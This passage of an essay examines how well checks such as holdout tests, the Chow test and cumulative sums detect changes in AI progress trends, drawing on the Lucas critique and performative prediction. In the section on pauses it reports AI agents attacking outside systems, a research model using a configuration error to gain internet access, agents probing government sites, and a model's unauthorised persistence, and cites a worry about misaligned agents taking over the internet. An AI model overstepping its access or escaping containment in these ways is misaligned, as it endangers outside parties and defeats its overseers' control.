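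Work output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the code was as concise as before and each line as useful, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

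A pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that assumption. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released four months later, and eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task and compares two AI systems rather than AI with no AI. But if METR repeated it with each new system, the results would show whether the help that researchers get is still growing. That would help distinguish feedback, which requires such growth, from a single change of slope, which doesn't.

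Revenue is much easier to observe from outside, but its growth can speed up without any feedback. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

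The most useful record would list research compute, headcount and measured uplift for each internal system, along with the date staff began using it. If progress kept accelerating while research compute and hiring stayed on their old trends, AI's help would be the most likely cause. If progress sped up and slowed down with the supply of chips for experiments, Tadepalli's explanation would look more plausible. METR saw data on headcount, training compute and AI use at Anthropic, but the public version of its assessment leaves out too much for anyone else to make the comparison.

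## What the checks can detect when developers change the process

Anthropic's acceleration is hard to interpret because many decisions inside the company could have caused it. Developers' decisions also affect other forecasts of AI progress, some much more than others. The table compares the seven cases. The original researchers didn't run a formal posterior predictive check in any of them. The holdout checks marked "new" are rough calculations from published figures, not the original researchers' work.

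| Forecast | What stayed fixed | Check | Problem found | Not detected | Did a developer's choice cause the miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla loss law | Training recipe | Residual plots and likelihood ratio tests | Rounding and a search that stopped early | Which well-fitting law holds at much larger scale | No |
| Loss and scores of larger models | Recipe, in most tests | Comparison with larger models left out of the fit | Unreliable forecasts of benchmark scores | Bends beyond the small runs | Only where training data changed |
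| Training compute, 2018 | Nothing | Comparison with later data; new holdout check | A huge overestimate, which the holdout check still passed | The coming slowdown | Probably, through budgets and hardware |
| METR's model of each system's horizon | Tasks and systems | Cross-validation; count of unanimous attempts | Uneven difficulty and linked attempts | Difficulty beyond 30 hours | No |
| METR's time-horizon trend | The measure, until January 2026 | Comparison with later data; new holdout check | Faster growth, about a year late | The speed-up in advance | Probably, through training for reasoning |
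| AI 2027 timelines | The forecasters' assumptions | Running the model backwards; comparison with later data | A bug, and too small an effect of AI on research | The horizon an automated coder needs | No |
| Capability index | The scale | Leave-future-out cross-validation; new holdout checks | The jump with reasoning models | Whether the latest speed-up will last | Possibly, through hiring, chips or use of AI |

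The checks were most useful when someone could train another model with the same recipe or score the same attempts again. They were least useful for the trends over time, where developers could change what they were doing between data points, a problem economists encountered in the 1970s.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relation that fits past data well can fail when a government relies on it. Economists of the time described the economy with an equation like this:

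y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people respond. Economists estimated θ from past data, then simulated different policies by changing x and keeping θ the same. Lucas objected that θ can change with policy, because it summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's rule for choosing x, then θ is a function θ(λ) and changes when the rule does.

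One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. Sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising, so they produce a little more in case the rise is specific to them. Output therefore goes above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output, and people have long expected 2 percent inflation. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal. An economist who fits a line to such years will predict that permanent inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal. But once people expect 6 percent, output returns to normal.

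No check on the old data could have exposed the error, because the fitted line was correct as long as the old policy lasted. Lucas wrote that comparisons of policies were invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period" or in short-term forecasting. Holdout checks have this limit as well as posterior predictive checks, because they assume that the process stays the same, and a change of policy violates that assumption.

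Lucas accepted that forecasters were doing well in the short term, but thought they did so by departing from their own theory. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted a forecast up or down after a run of misses in one direction. AI forecasters do something similar when they drop systems from before 2024. Lucas represented this practice with a model by Cooley and Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step each period. Forecasts from such a model can be good for the next few periods and nearly worthless in the long run. Suppose the growth rate of time horizons, measured in doublings per month, takes a random step each month, typically of 0.01. This drift adds an error of about 0.24 doublings to a forecast one year ahead and 1.9 doublings to one four years ahead.

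### Forecasts that change what they predict

Lucas was concerned with policy changes. A forecast can also change the outcome if people act on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They write the distribution of the data as D(θ), where θ now stands for the parameters of the predictive model in use. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces.

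*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy enough to invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ. If the outcome lies in a bounded range and R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication.

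Suppose AI time horizons would double three times next year if the public forecast were two doublings, and each extra doubling in the forecast makes developers more cautious, which reduces progress by half a doubling. A forecast of 3 then produces 2.5. A forecaster who publishes 2.5 the next year gets 2.75, and one who keeps correcting this way settles on 2.67, which matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges like this when the data respond weakly enough to the model. If each extra doubling in the forecast reduced progress by 1.5 doublings, the forecasts would swing up and down by more each year.

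The result also fails if R jumps. Suppose developers stop for half the year whenever the forecast is 2.8 doublings or more, which cuts the year's progress from 3 doublings to 1.5. Progress is then 1.5 doublings after any forecast of 2.8 or more and 3 doublings after any lower forecast, so no published forecast can be right.

It isn't clear how far this describes AI forecasting today. The theory assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response, but developers' views have changed too quickly for that. The clearest example of someone acting on a trend is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and argued that companies should slow down. If they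 do and no such takeover happens, we will learn little from the outcome about whether his worry was justified.

Performativity can also make a forecast look better than it is. *Performative Prediction* by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguishes learning, or predicting well under current conditions, from steering, or pushing the outcome towards the prediction. A company that forecasts the date of its next system can make the forecast come true by rushing or delaying the release. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that influence outcomes while making predictions computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes. Such a forecast could pass a holdout check without showing how fast AI would have improved had the forecast not been made.

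### Recipes, budgets and benchmarks

A scaling law's constants depend on the training recipe, so they resemble Lucas's θ(λ). The Kaplan law's exponent was right for one way of setting the learning rate and counting parameters, but wrong for the recipes developers used later. A published law can also limit the evidence that could correct it. If every developer follows Chinchilla and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, their new runs can't show whether another ratio would be better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a performatively stable model to an echo chamber, because the data that result from using it never contradict it. Developers can avoid this problem with little compute by training a few small models at other ratios.

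Budgets are harder to test by experiment. The 2018 compute trend came from companies deciding that larger runs were worth paying for. The rule behind those decisions might have stayed constant, such as spending more as long as the expected return covers the cost. But even under a constant rule, spending levels off once costs rise or returns fall short. A forecaster who extends the spending trend assumes that nothing the rule depends on will change.

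Lucas thought some drift came from technological change rather than from people adapting their decisions, and that a random walk probably described that part well. The speed-up of 2024 seems to have both causes, since developers had to discover that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning and also decide to fund it. Even a perfect account of how they set budgets would not have predicted the discovery.

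When developers train for a benchmark, the score may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, as another name for Goodhart's law. A developer can train for METR-style tasks without having seen any forecast. A forecast of scores might then remain accurate while a forecast of useful work based on those scores fails, and no check on the scores would reveal the failure.

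### Pauses and pacing

In 2026 developers began to slow some of their work on purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many research jobs involving its Astra models had stopped until they could meet new security rules. The company said it slowed this work because its AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, in what it called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

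In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

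A short pause delays all later systems by the same amount. A delayed release changes a system's date on METR's chart but not its abilities. At the recent pace, a two-month delay makes the system appear 0.56 doublings lower relative to the trend. If the company skips that version and releases its successor, the series loses a point. Dating systems from when staff could first use them, as METR did at Anthropic, avoids the problem but requires inside information.

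New safeguards can also take up computing power permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a developer with a fixed supply of chips added that overhead to all of its computing, about 83 percent of its compute would be left for the work itself. With training compute doubling every 5.2 months, this would cause a one-time delay of about 1.4 months, and the growth rate afterwards would be the same.

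These measures were modest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Amodei's proposals would go further. His September essay called for coordinated limits on the rate of unchecked progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposed a halt but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors. Speed limits could change the slope of a trend instead of shifting it once.

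Lucas thought economists may be able to work out how people will respond to a government rule that is announced and widely understood, but not to a series of decisions with no stated pattern. By that standard, OpenAI's pauses were hard to forecast. In September it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gave outsiders no date and no test they could apply. A legal speed limit would be easier to include in a forecast because everyone could read it. But Lucas also wanted to estimate people's responses from past data on other rules, and no developer has yet worked under a speed limit of this kind. The first forecasts under one would have to guess how far companies could offset the limit by other means, such as improving their software.

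### Tests that look for a break

Statisticians have tools designed for changes of this kind. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, asks whether two lines fit a series better than one by more than chance would explain. The analyst chooses a date, fits one line to the whole series and a separate line to each side of the date, and compares the sums of squared residuals (RSS):

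F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after)/k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after)/(n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of constants in each line, which is two. In the invented series whose growth rose from about 1 per step to 1.5, a single line fitted to all seven points has an RSS of 0.453. A line fitted to the first five has an RSS of 0.036, and a line fitted to the last two has an RSS of zero. F is 17.4 and the p-value is 0.02. The joint holdout check gave the same p-value because the two tests are equivalent when there are only two later points.

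The p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest F statistic needs a higher threshold, about twice as high in one common large-sample version of the test.

A cumulative sum suits a forecaster who checks each new system as it arrives. Let z be a system's miss divided by the standard deviation the forecast implies. After each release, the forecaster updates a running total:

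S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Small misses cancel out, and subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary scatter from building up. If the misses are mostly on one side, S climbs, and the forecaster raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit such as 4. A second total with the sign of z reversed can detect a slowdown.

A Bayesian change-point model assigns a prior probability of a break to every possible date and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the doubling time has just fallen from seven months to four, and otherwise expects no change. New systems arrive every two months and scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. If they fall exactly on the faster trend, the probability of a break rises to 18 percent after six months and 89 percent after a year. These figures are optimistic because the forecaster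 already knows the date and the new doubling time, and only has to decide whether the change happened.

Like predictive checks, these tools can detect a break only from data that come after it. A forecaster tracking a trend in AI progress therefore has to wait for new systems and for someone to test them.

### How long detection takes

The time needed to detect a change depends on its size and on how widely systems scatter around the trend. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the growth rate rises from 1/7 to 1/4 of a doubling a month, so the gap between the new trend and the old forecast grows by 0.107 doublings a month. Single systems scattered around METR's original trend by about half a doubling, and an equal amount of extra measurement error for the newest systems would raise the standard deviation of a single-system forecast to about 0.7 doublings. The 95 percent band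 would then extend 1.37 doublings either side of the old forecast, and the new trend would leave it after 1.37/0.107, or about 13 months.

Even then, a new system has only a 50 percent chance of falling outside the band. The forecaster has to wait about 18 months for that chance to reach 80 percent.

Uncertainty about the old slope makes the wait longer, because the band widens with time. If the forecaster knows where the line stood when growth changed, but knows its slope only with a standard error of 0.04 doublings a month, the expected path takes about 19 months to leave the band. If the standard error is above 0.055, the path never leaves, because the band widens faster than the path moves away from the old line. The path stays inside the band whenever the 95 percent interval for the old growth rate includes the new rate. This helps explain how the 2018 compute forecast passed its check,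 since the interval for its doubling time just included the later doubling time.

METR's trend behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. With a new doubling time of 3.6 months, the expected path leaves the band after about 10 months. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out about six and nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither was clearly inconsistent with the old trend line. Opus 4.6, which came out a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was the first model that was clearly inconsistent with it.

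Most of the slowdowns that developers have tried would be harder to detect. At 3.6 months per doubling, a two-week pause sets progress back by 0.13 doublings. A forecaster would need about 115 later systems with independent errors to detect the shift in their average. A single system would have to arrive about five months late to fall outside the band. The checks would eventually detect a rule that slowed every generation. If the rule added two months to a six-month development cycle and each generation improved as much as before, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 4.8 months, and the expected path would leave the band after about 20 months.

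A slowdown can also reduce the number of releases, leaving the forecaster with fewer results to check the forecast against just when the process has changed. To detect the slowdown, the forecaster has to treat the absence of a new record as evidence, for example by stating beforehand how likely it is that no system will pass 80 hours by a given date.

### False alarms, related systems and wide ranges

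Repeating a calibrated 5 percent check on twelve releases over two years gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a threshold of about 0.004 for each check instead of 0.05. In the example where growth speeds up from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, the stricter threshold lengthens the expected wait for detection from 13 months to 19.

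Cumulative sums strike a better balance between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a release every two months and misses of exactly the expected size, S passes 4 at the seventh release, 14 months after the change. If the old line still holds, the pair of totals gives a false alarm about once in 170 releases, compared with once in 20 for the single-system check.

Those figures assume independent errors, which AI releases don't have. Several systems from one company may share a training method, and all of them take the same tests. If the misses of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, five systems provide as much information about the average miss as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of systems can provide more than two independent ones would. A run of misses that looks persuasive on a chart could come from one oddity in the test suite, as METR's change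 of tasks in January 2026 illustrates.

A forecaster can avoid false alarms by publishing a wider range, but real changes then take longer to detect. With a standard deviation of 2 doublings instead of 0.7, the expected path would take about three years to leave the band. The forecast would pass its check until then, even as the old line became too low by a factor of more than 14. Comparing the forecast's log scores with those of a rival forecast helps detect such changes.

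### Forecasts that allow for change

One remedy is to include future breaks in the prior, as a forecaster could for a scaling law that might bend. Someone who expects a break with 20 percent probability each year gives it a 59 percent chance of happening within four years, which widens the forecast range for year four. The 20 percent is mostly a guess, though, because METR's series shows perhaps one break in seven years. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from one in nearly 300 years to one every 15 months. The forecaster also has to guess how large the breaks will be, and allowing for very large ones makes the forecast almost impossible to reject.

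Averaging over several curves would have helped with Moss's paths for METR's data, which fitted about equally well but gave different dates. It doesn't address a change in the process, because every curve in the average is still smooth and describes developers who carry on as before. Box's objection to comparing models also applies to averages, since an average can't include a curve that nobody thought of.

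A causal model of the inputs goes further because it can represent a decision directly. If a company halves its training budget, a model that multiplies spending by compute per dollar gives a new forecast of its compute, and a scaling law converts that into a forecast of loss. This works only if the decision doesn't change the rest of the model. OpenAI's August measures stopped research jobs as well as training runs, so subtracting two weeks of training from a forecast would understate their effect.

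The effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts is harder to model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a prediction as an intervention that influences the outcome alongside the facts behind the prediction. To separate the two influences, a forecaster needs cases where the same facts led to different predictions. Such cases are hard to find in the AI industry, which has a handful of well-known forecasts, all based on much the same data.

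Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by stating the conditions their forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project does this when it assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It would be more useful to give separate forecasts for a few specific policies, such as no restrictions, a fixed wait between generations, and a cap on training compute. Once it is clear which policy developers followed, critics can test the matching forecast. Outsiders must be able to observe the conditions. A condition like "if nobody slows down much" would let forecasters excuse almost any miss, especially after a year in which companies paused some work and continued the rest.

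Finally, a forecaster can say in advance what would count as failure. For METR's trend, this might mean specifying the test suite, the systems that qualify, the statistic, the limit that triggers an alarm, and what to do if METR changes its tasks. This answers Eddy's worry about tests that analysts invent after seeing the data, and it lets the forecaster know the rate of false alarms. It also takes almost no effort and prevents the forecaster from explaining away each miss, though it doesn't make breaks easier to detect.

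I would combine the last two.

### Whether a late alarm is useful

A defender of predictive checks can reply that a late alarm is much better than none, because many forecasts look years ahead. In the example where growth speeds up from seven-month to four-month doublings, suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour when growth changes, and a government wants to know when the horizon will reach a work month of 167 hours. This would take 52 months under the old trend, but it actually takes 30. The alarm is due after 13 months, which leaves the government about 17 months to prepare. Without the alarm, the government would think it still had 39 months at that point.

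The forecaster will know the new growth rate only roughly by then. With six new systems, one every two months, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time would run from about 3.1 to 5.6 months, which puts the work month 13 to 23 months away. That whole range is well before the old date, so the alarm is useful despite the uncertainty.

The alarm would have come too late for someone planning for an eight-hour horizon. The old line predicts that horizon after 21 months, but it arrives after 12, a month before the alarm. A check is useful only for events further off than its delay, and the stricter threshold adds six months to that delay.

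The checks protect forecasters least if AI's help with research keeps accelerating growth. A failed check after a year would show that the old trend line no longer fit, but not whether growth was still accelerating. If it was, a new straight line would soon be too low as well, and each later failed check would leave less time to act.

Forecasters can learn about a deliberate pause sooner from a company's statements than from any test. OpenAI disclosed pauses that would not have stood out in METR's data even years later. Forecasters can adjust for such a pause as soon as the company discloses it and says how much work has stopped.
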